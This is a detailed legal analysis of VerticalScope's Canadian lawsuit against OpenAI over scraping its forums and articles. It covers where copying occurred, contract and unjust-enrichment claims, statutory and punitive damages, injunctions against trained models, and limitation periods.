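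The facts may not help VerticalScope either. It runs its websites from Toronto but does not say that the servers holding the truck review are in Canada. It also says it uses a content delivery network, which typically keeps copies of pages on servers around the world and sends each visitor the copy from a nearby server. OpenAI's crawler in Iowa might have received the review from a server in Chicago, in which case no part of that visit crossed the border.

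### *Clare v. Meta*

On 24 November 2026, the Federal Court applied the territorial limit to AI training in *Clare v. Meta Platforms*, 2026 FC 1457. Justice Gagné struck out the statement of claim in a proposed class action, according to Sookman. The plaintiffs, including Kerry Clare, Stephen Burrows and Arianne Des Rochers, accused Meta of infringing authors' copyright in building its Llama language models. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) says the authors lost because Meta did the copying and training in the United States.

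Courts normally strike out a claim only if it clearly cannot succeed. Such a ruling is therefore a stronger warning to VerticalScope than a loss after a trial, which might have depended on the evidence about Llama. However, it does not establish that Meta's training was fair dealing, or that training in Canada would be lawful. If the authors can amend their claim, they would need to allege acts by Meta in Canada, such as using a Canadian server to run a model that contains their books.

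The ruling in *Clare* is compatible with the Toronto Star decisions because they addressed different issues. In the Toronto Star case, OpenAI argued unsuccessfully that the Ontario court had no power to hear the case, whereas the result in *Clare* depended on where the alleged copying took place. OpenAI could now try a similar argument in Ontario by asking a judge to strike out the parts of the publishers' or VerticalScope's claim that concern training abroad.

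Neither Justice Gagné's decision nor *Sirius* binds the Ontario court. Ontario and federal courts can both hear copyright cases, and an Ontario judge may disagree with the federal courts about the Act. The judge would probably still give *Sirius* a lot of weight, because it is an appeal court's reading of a federal statute and a different reading would make the outcome depend on where a plaintiff sued. More rulings may come soon, as Entangled Text reports that authors' lawsuits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Québec, and that Meta made the same territorial argument at a hearing in October.

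### Training

VerticalScope's claim over training is the one most vulnerable to *Clare*. If OpenAI downloaded the truck review to Iowa, cleaned the text there and used it to train a model in Texas, it made every copy in the United States. On the reasoning in *Clare*, none of those copies would infringe Canadian copyright, even though the review came from a Toronto company.

VerticalScope does not directly allege that OpenAI trained its models in Canada. It says that OpenAI uses rented computers for processing, and it refers to computers in Canada "insofar as" OpenAI uses them. It says only OpenAI knows whether it does. A judge could let that allegation stand until the two sides exchange documents, but OpenAI could argue that VerticalScope is guessing.

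In the British case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim over training because it had too little evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. VerticalScope could avoid the same outcome if records showed that OpenAI had stored a training dataset containing its forum posts in Canada, even briefly, because saving the posts there would be reproduction in Canada.

VerticalScope also pleads that "academic cloud platforms" in Canada store Common Crawl's data, but this alone does not show that OpenAI copied anything in Canada. If OpenAI downloaded the review from a Canadian platform to Iowa, it made its copy in Iowa. The copy that stayed in Canada belonged to somebody else, and VerticalScope does not accuse OpenAI of putting it there. OpenAI also did not need to use a Canadian platform, since Common Crawl's main archive is on Amazon's servers in Virginia.

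American copyright law applies to copying in Iowa, and it protects Canadian works. VerticalScope could sue over that copying in the United States, where OpenAI would argue fair use. VerticalScope has not asked the Ontario court to apply American copyright law, so if the territorial argument succeeds, the infringement claim would not cover most of the training.

### Hosting a model in Toronto

VerticalScope has a stronger argument when it alleges that OpenAI's models, data and services are on servers in Canada, including a Microsoft data centre in Toronto. The Copyright Act applies to acts in Toronto, wherever OpenAI trained the model. The reasoning in *Clare* should therefore not defeat this part of the claim, at least until the court has heard the evidence.

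But a model on a Canadian server infringes VerticalScope's reproduction right only if it contains a copy of VerticalScope's articles, which OpenAI denies. Even if it does, OpenAI might argue that Microsoft installed the model in Toronto. VerticalScope would then have to show that OpenAI authorised Microsoft to install it.

The rules on secondary infringement give VerticalScope another way to connect foreign training with Canada. Section 27 of the Copyright Act covers distributing copies and importing them for sale or distribution, and it extends to copies made abroad that would have infringed "if they had been made in Canada". Parliament was typically targeting imports such as pirated books, which a seller could otherwise print legally in another country and bring across the border.

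A model that contained the truck review might be comparable to that shipment. The judge would have to ask whether the copy would have infringed if OpenAI had made it in Canada, so Canadian fair dealing would matter even though the training took place in Texas. VerticalScope pleads that OpenAI distributes and possesses its works, but not that OpenAI imports them, so it might need to amend its claim.

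OpenAI could answer that a model is not a copy of the review, that sending a file over the internet is not importing, and that it doesn't sell or distribute its models when it runs them on servers it rents and sends customers only the output. The last argument is harder to make if OpenAI gives Microsoft a copy of a model to run for Microsoft's customers. The special rule about foreign copies also arguably undercuts VerticalScope's broader position on training, because Parliament would have had less need for the rule if making those copies already infringed Canadian copyright.

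If the hosting claim succeeds, it may cover only a short part of the period since 2015. VerticalScope does not say which OpenAI models were hosted on Canadian servers or when the hosting began.

### Answering people in Canada

If someone in Toronto asks ChatGPT about the truck and receives four paragraphs of the AutoGuide.com review, Canada is the country of reception, even if the answer came from a server in Iowa. OpenAI also offers the service to Canadians. This output therefore has a much stronger connection to Canada than the training did. *Clare* should not prevent VerticalScope from suing over it, although a lawful summary does not become infringing just because it meets the territorial test.

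When ChatGPT retrieves a page, it both copies the page and sends an answer, and the two acts must be considered separately. If OpenAI's software loaded the review in Iowa for a user in Toronto, then under *Sirius* the Act would not cover that copy, but the answer could still infringe when it reached Toronto. If the software ran in the Toronto data centre, the Act would cover the copying as well. OpenAI's records might show where each step happened, although cloud companies can move work between data centres from one minute to the next.

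The limit on answers would probably exclude much of VerticalScope's audience. An answer sent from Iowa to a reader in Ohio has little connection with Canada, even if it quotes a Canadian company's review. VerticalScope says that Canadians are the most frequent visitors to many of its sites, but it also runs sites apparently aimed at Americans, such as utahconcealedcarry.com. It does not say how many of its 90 million monthly users are Canadian.

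RedFlagDeals has the clearest Canadian audience, but the infringement claim doesn't cover its forum posts. AutoGuide.com has professional reviews that VerticalScope can sue over, but a review of a pickup truck is as useful to Americans as to Canadians. The territorial limit therefore mainly limits the infringement claim to articles that OpenAI hosted in Canada or quoted to Canadians.

### Claims that do not depend on where the copy was made

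A contract can cover conduct in another country. If OpenAI promised not to copy the truck review or the tire thread, copying either one would break that promise whether OpenAI saved the page in Toronto or Iowa. The contract claim, which includes the forum posts, could therefore cover the foreign training that *Clare* puts outside the Copyright Act. This may also explain why VerticalScope chose the Ontario court, since the Federal Court normally cannot hear contract claims.

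OpenAI would probably respond that VerticalScope is using its website terms to extend Canadian copyright law to the United States. That would add a territorial point to OpenAI's argument that copyright law displaces the contract claim. The point is not especially strong, because companies often make contracts about what they will do abroad.

The Ontario choice-of-law clause determines which law a judge uses to interpret the contract. It does not solve VerticalScope's copyright problem, because two parties cannot agree to extend the Copyright Act to a place where Parliament did not apply it.

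The territorial limit's effect on the circumvention claim is less clear. *Sirius* was about reproduction, whereas circumvention means getting past a barrier. If a crawler in Iowa got past a firewall in Toronto, VerticalScope could argue that the circumvention happened at the firewall, just as a person can break into a computer from another country. OpenAI could argue that it happened where its software ran. VerticalScope's view seems more natural, but a content delivery network may run the firewall from many places, including Iowa. VerticalScope would then have to prove which server the crawler got past, or persuade a judge that harm to a Toronto company is enough.

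## What VerticalScope says it lost and what it could recover

VerticalScope alleges that it lost advertising revenue and licence fees. It says people who get an answer from ChatGPT have less reason to visit the company's sites, where they would see ads, and that OpenAI has never paid it a licence fee. VerticalScope puts no figure on either loss, but its financial results and the prices of other forum licences give a rough idea of the amounts.

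### Lost visitors

VerticalScope's forums were still gaining users more than a year after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. VerticalScope (2023) reported more than 100 million monthly users for the third quarter of 2023, and VerticalScope (2024) reported a record 122 million for the same quarter of 2024. The audience then shrank by almost a third, to 83 million in the third quarter of 2025 (VerticalScope, 2025).

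The company reports in US dollars. Its adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation, amortization and certain other items.

| Period | Revenue | Adjusted EBITDA | Monthly users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2023 | $15.5 million | About $6.8 million | Over 100 million |
| Third quarter 2024 | $17.8 million | $7.4 million | 122 million |
| Third quarter 2025 | $14.7 million | $6.2 million | 83 million |
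| First quarter 2026 | $11.6 million | $2.3 million | About 90 million |
| Second quarter 2026 | $13.8 million | $4.5 million | About 103 million |

VerticalScope (2026) reported revenue of $58.1 million for 2025, down from $69.1 million in 2024, and a net loss of $8.0 million after roughly breaking even the year before. It completed six acquisitions in 2025, which probably made the decline in revenue look smaller. *VerticalScope (TSE:FORA) Downgraded by ATB Cormark Capital Markets* (Walen, 2026) gives revenue of C$18.66 million for the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed C$1.40 to the US dollar, that is about US$13.3 million, or 9% less than a year earlier.

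OpenAI can point out that VerticalScope's audience grew for almost two years after ChatGPT came out. But for most of that time ChatGPT answered mainly from what it had learned in training. OpenAI launched its search feature at the end of October 2024 and opened it to free users that December, shortly before VerticalScope's traffic fell. This timing is consistent with VerticalScope's theory about retrieval but doesn't prove it.

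VerticalScope's explanations to investors are a bigger problem for its case. In November 2025 it blamed "traffic fluctuations from search-based sources". MarketBeat's *VerticalScope Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reports that the fall in search traffic reduced revenue from programmatic ads, which are bought through automated systems, by $4.1 million in one quarter, more than the entire $3.1 million drop in the company's revenue. Management also told investors that the next quarter's 23% fall in revenue came "almost entirely" from programmatic ads, and that ad prices had been unusually weak, according to Stock Alarm (2026). Two weeks before suing, VerticalScope (2026) compared its latest quarter with the "peak pre-algorithm traffic volumes" of early 2025, apparently referring to a change in Google's search rankings.

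None of these explanations mentions ChatGPT. The company's chief financial officer, Vince Bellissimo, came closest when he cited "structural changes driven by AI-mediated discovery". The phrase could refer to ChatGPT, but it also fits AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google puts above its search results.

Other publishers have lost search traffic too. Ziff Davis says its visits from Google's unpaid search results fell by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). People Inc., which owns Allrecipes, lost 26% of its core web sessions as AI Overviews spread (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). OpenAI would use figures like these to argue that Google did most of the damage. It could add that a forum company can lose search traffic and still make more money. Reddit's ad revenue rose 54% to $847m, although its search referrals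 fell by more than a million a week in October (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*).

VerticalScope (2026) reported 14% more monthly users in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But its definition of monthly users now explicitly includes visitors the company paid to attract, whom the previous quarter's definition did not mention. OpenAI could cite the rise as evidence that ChatGPT has done little lasting harm. VerticalScope could reply that it had to pay to attract some of those visitors, and it might try to claim the cost.

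If VerticalScope's revenue had stayed at its 2024 level, the company would have taken in about $17 million more between January 2025 and June 2026. Even if OpenAI had caused the whole decline, that would be a modest amount for a company of OpenAI's size. VerticalScope's lost profit could be lower than $17 million because it also cut costs, or higher if it would otherwise have kept growing. It can't recover losses caused by ChatGPT lawfully summarising a page.

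Page-level evidence would be more useful than company totals. Suppose OpenAI's records showed that ChatGPT had fetched some forum threads thousands of times and others hardly ever. If the heavily fetched threads lost many more readers than similar, rarely fetched threads with the same Google ranking, an expert could estimate how much of the loss was due to ChatGPT.

### What a licence might have cost

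In September 2025, VerticalScope made a deal with TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies for access. VerticalScope described the system as a "toll booth" that monitors AI traffic, authenticates it and charges for requests. Its chief executive, Chris Goodridge, said the forums' knowledge was important for both training and retrieval. The companies did not announce a price, and in November VerticalScope was still completing the technical work. Its August 2026 results did not include a figure for licensing revenue.

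The deal shows that VerticalScope was willing and able to sell access. That helps its claim for lost fees, but only for recent copying, because there is no public sign that it was offering licences to AI developers when OpenAI trained GPT-3 or GPT-4.

VerticalScope has continued to pursue licensing. In March 2026 it appointed Neil Oliver, a senior executive at Torstar, one of the publishers suing OpenAI, to its board. Goodridge mentioned Oliver's work on valuing and licensing content for AI.

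The best-known prices for forum content are Reddit's. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit signed with OpenAI that May without announcing a price, though press estimates have put it at around $70 million a year. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, also made a deal with OpenAI that month, but neither company disclosed the price.

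When Reddit went public in 2024, it reported more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments. VerticalScope's 2.3 billion posts are about 14% of that total. If Google's reported price were scaled down in proportion, VerticalScope's content would be worth about $8 million a year to one buyer, or about 14% of its 2025 revenue.

This estimate is very crude. Google's deal gives it a continuous supply of new posts from Reddit, a much busier site, and old threads about discontinued cars may be worth less. But some of VerticalScope's forums may cover subjects that Reddit covers badly. A pay-per-visit system like TollBit's could also produce a very different number. At an assumed half a cent per page, OpenAI would pay $500,000 for 100 million fetches.

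OpenAI can also argue that it would never have bought a licence. If VerticalScope had refused access in 2019, OpenAI could have trained on other websites instead. VerticalScope's best answer is that OpenAI later paid for forum content, which suggests it considered such content worth buying.

### Unjust enrichment

VerticalScope could seek the value of a licence through its claim for unjust enrichment, which does not require a contract or copyright infringement. It would have to show that OpenAI benefited, that VerticalScope suffered a corresponding loss and that OpenAI's gain had no juristic reason, or legal justification.

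The benefit is the easiest element to prove. If OpenAI copied the tire thread from RedFlagDeals, it got the text without paying and used it to build a commercial product.

The loss is less obvious because the thread was still on RedFlagDeals after OpenAI copied it. VerticalScope would say it lost the chance to charge for access. OpenAI could answer that the forum members wrote the thread, so any loss is theirs. But VerticalScope pays to host and moderate the forums, and a judge might accept that it lost something of its own when OpenAI took the results of that work for free.

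Most of the dispute would probably be about juristic reason. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Garland v. Consumers' Gas* (2004), the plaintiff must first show that none of the established reasons, such as a contract, a gift or a rule of law, applies. The defendant can then try to show another reason to keep the benefit, based on what the parties reasonably expected and on public policy.

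OpenAI might say that VerticalScope gave the thread to anyone who asked for it, which resembles a gift. VerticalScope would reply that its Terms of Use limited what visitors could do with it. But if the terms bound OpenAI, VerticalScope can sue for breach of contract and hardly needs unjust enrichment. If they did not, it is harder to explain why OpenAI should have expected to pay for a page that everyone else could read for free. Copyright law might be another juristic reason, if it allowed the copying.

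At the second step, VerticalScope can cite OpenAI's licences with other companies as evidence that commercial users of large archives expect to pay. OpenAI can respond that search engines have copied public web pages for decades without paying, and that a general duty to pay for useful information would be very hard to limit. VerticalScope could reply that search engines send readers back to the page.

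Still, this claim could cover forum posts that OpenAI took from Common Crawl, which the contract and circumvention claims may not cover. That breadth is unusual and may make a judge reluctant to accept the claim.

### Compensation and OpenAI's profits

For breach of contract, a court normally tries to put the plaintiff where it would have been if the defendant had kept its promise. OpenAI's alleged promise was not to copy the forums, so keeping it would not have produced a licence fee. VerticalScope might have kept more visitors, but it would have to prove how many. In *Century 21*, the real estate company could not show a loss from the breach and received only $1,000 for it.

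VerticalScope could ask for the fee the two companies would have agreed on in a hypothetical negotiation. In *One Step v. Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court limited this kind of award to cases where the broken promise protected something like a valuable asset, such as intellectual property. An Ontario judge might apply that reasoning to a large content archive, though VerticalScope would again be relying on posts whose copyright belongs mostly to other people.

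Under section 35 of the Copyright Act, VerticalScope can recover its own losses from infringement plus a share of the infringer's profits, as long as it doesn't count the same money twice. To establish those profits, VerticalScope has to prove only the revenue OpenAI earned from the infringement, and OpenAI then has to prove its costs.

That rule may help VerticalScope less than it seems to. VerticalScope says OpenAI earns billions of dollars a year, but that is revenue, and OpenAI spends enormous sums on computers. VerticalScope also has to connect the money to its Owned Works, such as the truck review on AutoGuide.com. OpenAI would say it would have sold just as many subscriptions without the review.

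The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about patents in *Monsanto v. Schmeiser* (2004). A farmer had grown canola containing a patented gene that made it resistant to a weedkiller. He had not used the weedkiller on the crop, and he earned no more than he would have from ordinary canola, so he owed Monsanto none of his profits. If a judge applied that comparison here, VerticalScope's share of OpenAI's profits could be close to zero.

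VerticalScope also wants OpenAI's profits for breach of contract. This remedy, called disgorgement, does not require the plaintiff to prove a matching loss, but the Supreme Court severely limited it in *Atlantic Lottery Corp. v. Babstock* (2020). Gamblers in Newfoundland and Labrador said that the province's video lottery machines were deceptive and sued for the operator's profits without trying to prove their own losses. The court threw out the whole claim by five votes to four. The majority said that disgorgement for breach of contract is for exceptional cases, where other remedies are inadequate and the plaintiff has a legitimate interest in stopping the defendant's profitable activity.

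VerticalScope could argue that this is such a case because nobody can trace one forum's contribution through a model with billions of weights. The argument is reasonable, but VerticalScope's TollBit deal weakens it, because a company willing to sell access to its forums will struggle to show that money can't compensate it for unpaid access.

*Babstock* also limits the unjust enrichment claim. Such a claim is usually meant to return what the defendant gained at the plaintiff's expense, so it would not entitle VerticalScope to all of OpenAI's profits.

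### Statutory damages

VerticalScope can avoid most of these problems by choosing statutory damages, which replace compensation and profits for copyright infringement. It can make this choice at any time before final judgment. Under section 38.1 of the Copyright Act, a court can award between $500 and $20,000 for each work if the infringement was commercial. VerticalScope asks for the maximum for each Owned Work, or whatever sum the court thinks just.

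The award is per work and covers all the infringements in the lawsuit. If OpenAI used the truck review to train five models, VerticalScope would still get one award for that review. VerticalScope has not said how many Owned Works there are, so the table below assumes 10,000. Amounts are in Canadian dollars.

| Amount per work | Total for 10,000 works | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | $200 million | Maximum, and the amount VerticalScope requests |
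| About $4,200 | About $42 million | The American settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, at C$1.40 to the US dollar |
| $500 | $5 million | Ordinary minimum |
| $250 | $2.5 million | Two Canadian cases about content copied from websites |
| $10 | $100,000 | Approximate upper end of the award per work in a Canadian case about online obituaries |

The maximum award would be about four times the C$47.6 million market value of VerticalScope's parent on 13 November 2026, using Walen's figure. That valuation may be out of date, since trading in the shares stopped ten days later pending news, according to *Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization Trading Halt* (2026).

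Courts have awarded the maximum before. In *Nintendo v. King*, most of the award was $20,000 for each of 585 games. In choosing an amount, a judge considers whether the defendant acted in good faith, how both sides behaved and whether other companies need deterring. The defendant in *Nintendo* was a retailer whose business was based on circumvention, while OpenAI can argue that it honestly believed training was legal.

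The judge can also award less than $500 if there is more than one work in a "single medium" and even the minimum would produce a total grossly out of proportion to the infringement. OpenAI could argue that a website or a training dataset is a single medium. VerticalScope could reply that it publishes on many separate sites.

Such reductions are fairly common when someone copies a lot of online material. The real estate agents in *Century 21* received $250 per work. In *Rallysport Direct v. 2424508 Ontario* (2020), the Federal Court awarded $250 for each of 1,430 product photos that a car parts business had copied from a competitor's website. In *Thomson v. Afterlife Network* (2019), a website copied more than a million obituaries and photos. The minimum would have come to at least hundreds of millions of dollars, so the court awarded $10 million in statutory damages.

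Given these cases, an award of $200 million for 10,000 articles seems unlikely, although the court might want a larger sum to deter a company as rich as OpenAI. OpenAI could also seek a lower minimum of $200 per work by proving that it had no reasonable grounds to believe it was infringing. For its early non-profit research, it might argue that the infringement was non-commercial, in which case the range is $100 to $5,000 for all the works together.

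The *Bartz* settlement is a limited guide to what VerticalScope could recover. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay US$1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, or roughly US$3,000 each before lawyers' fees. But it was settling claims that it had downloaded pirated copies, after the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use. American statutory damages can reach US$150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic risked having to pay much more at trial. VerticalScope published its articles openly on the web, and most of them are far shorter than a book.

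### Punitive damages

VerticalScope also wants punitive damages, which it can seek even if it chooses statutory damages. It says OpenAI's behaviour was a "marked departure from the standards of decent commercial behaviour". That wording follows the test in *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance* (2002), in which the Supreme Court allowed $1 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had accused a family of burning down their own house without good evidence. The court said punitive damages should be exceptional, and a judge should award them only if the other remedies are not enough to punish and deter.

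To get punitive damages for breach of contract, VerticalScope must show that OpenAI also committed a separate legal wrong, so it would probably need to win on copyright infringement or circumvention too. Its strongest evidence would be that OpenAI disguised its crawlers after a site had tried to block them, as VerticalScope alleges when it says OpenAI "surreptitiously frustrates" efforts to opt out. It would be much harder to show outrageous conduct if OpenAI trained on public pages in the honest belief that this was fair dealing. In *Nintendo v. King*, the Federal Court awarded $1 million in punitive damages.

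### What an injunction could do to a trained model

VerticalScope wants a permanent injunction that would stop OpenAI from "obtaining and/or using" its works without written consent. OpenAI could stop the collection fairly easily by blocking its crawlers from VerticalScope's sites, preventing ChatGPT from retrieving their pages, and removing text from those sites when it builds its next dataset. Copies of the text on other websites would be harder to find.

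The word "using" is more difficult. OpenAI says it cannot feasibly make a model forget particular information, so it could not simply delete the truck review from a trained model. A judge could interpret the order in several ways:

- OpenAI must stop using the saved text to train new models, but can keep running its existing ones.
- OpenAI must also filter ChatGPT's answers so that they do not repeat VerticalScope's content.
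- OpenAI must stop running any model that it trained on the content, until it has trained a replacement without it.

The last order would be extremely expensive compared with the harm, especially if the review made up a tiny fraction of the training data. A judge would have more reason to consider it if the model contained a copy of the review, but could still choose filtering instead. VerticalScope has not specifically asked the court to order OpenAI to destroy its datasets or models. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw its models.

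OpenAI also replaces its models often. By the time an Ontario court gave final judgment, the company might have retired every model that existed when VerticalScope sued. An order covering the stored datasets could then matter more than one covering those models, because OpenAI can reuse the datasets.

The court can add the "wide injunction" that VerticalScope seeks under section 39.1 only if it finds infringement, grants an ordinary injunction and thinks OpenAI is likely to infringe VerticalScope's other works. The order can cover works that did not exist when the lawsuit began, so VerticalScope would not have to sue again over each new work.

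The court could also make an order that applies outside Canada. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google later persuaded an American court to block the order's enforcement in the United States, and OpenAI would probably try to do the same.

An injunction may help VerticalScope most in negotiations. If OpenAI needed VerticalScope's written consent to keep using the forums, VerticalScope could ask for a licence fee much higher than its provable losses.

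### How far back can VerticalScope claim?

VerticalScope sued on 26 May 2026 over copying that it says began in 2015. Ontario's Limitations Act generally gives a plaintiff two years to sue for breach of contract or unjust enrichment. The Copyright Act allows three years for infringement and circumvention, but a court applies that limit only if the defendant raises it.

Both periods start when the plaintiff knew, or reasonably should have known, about the wrong. Under the Ontario law, the court presumes that VerticalScope knew on the day the wrong happened unless VerticalScope proves otherwise. In *Grant Thornton v. New Brunswick* (2021), the Supreme Court held that time starts once a plaintiff has, or should have, enough facts to draw a "plausible inference" that the defendant is liable.

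Whether VerticalScope sued in time over the oldest copying depends heavily on when it should have known about it. If it should have known by ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, it sued too late on both the contract and copyright claims. If it should have known by August 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPTBot, its contract claim over earlier copying expired in August 2025, but its copyright claim was still in time. If it had no reason to suspect OpenAI until the Canadian publishers sued in November 2024, both claims were in time.

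OpenAI can argue for an early date. It disclosed in 2020 that it had trained GPT-3 on Common Crawl, whose index anyone can search. In April 2023, the *Washington Post* published a tool for looking up websites in a large dataset made from Common Crawl. That dataset was Google's, but a company with more than 1,200 forums might reasonably have started asking what other AI developers were using.

VerticalScope can respond that suspecting AI companies in general did not mean it knew OpenAI had copied RedFlagDeals or AutoGuide.com. It could add that OpenAI kept its training data secret and used crawlers under other names. This is a good argument about the undeclared crawlers. It is less convincing about Common Crawl, because the archive is public and VerticalScope's own claim relies on that.

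The time limits would not end the lawsuit, because each new act of copying can start a new period. VerticalScope can sue in time over visits since 26 May 2024 for breach of contract, and over copying since 26 May 2023 for copyright infringement, even without arguing that it discovered the scraping late. The July 2024 terms and later versions, which mention scraping, cover nearly all of the period for the contract claim.

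Losing the older allegations would also cost VerticalScope less under statutory damages than under other remedies. If OpenAI copied a 2016 truck review in 2019 and again in 2024, VerticalScope could still claim up to $20,000 for that review based on the 2024 copy.
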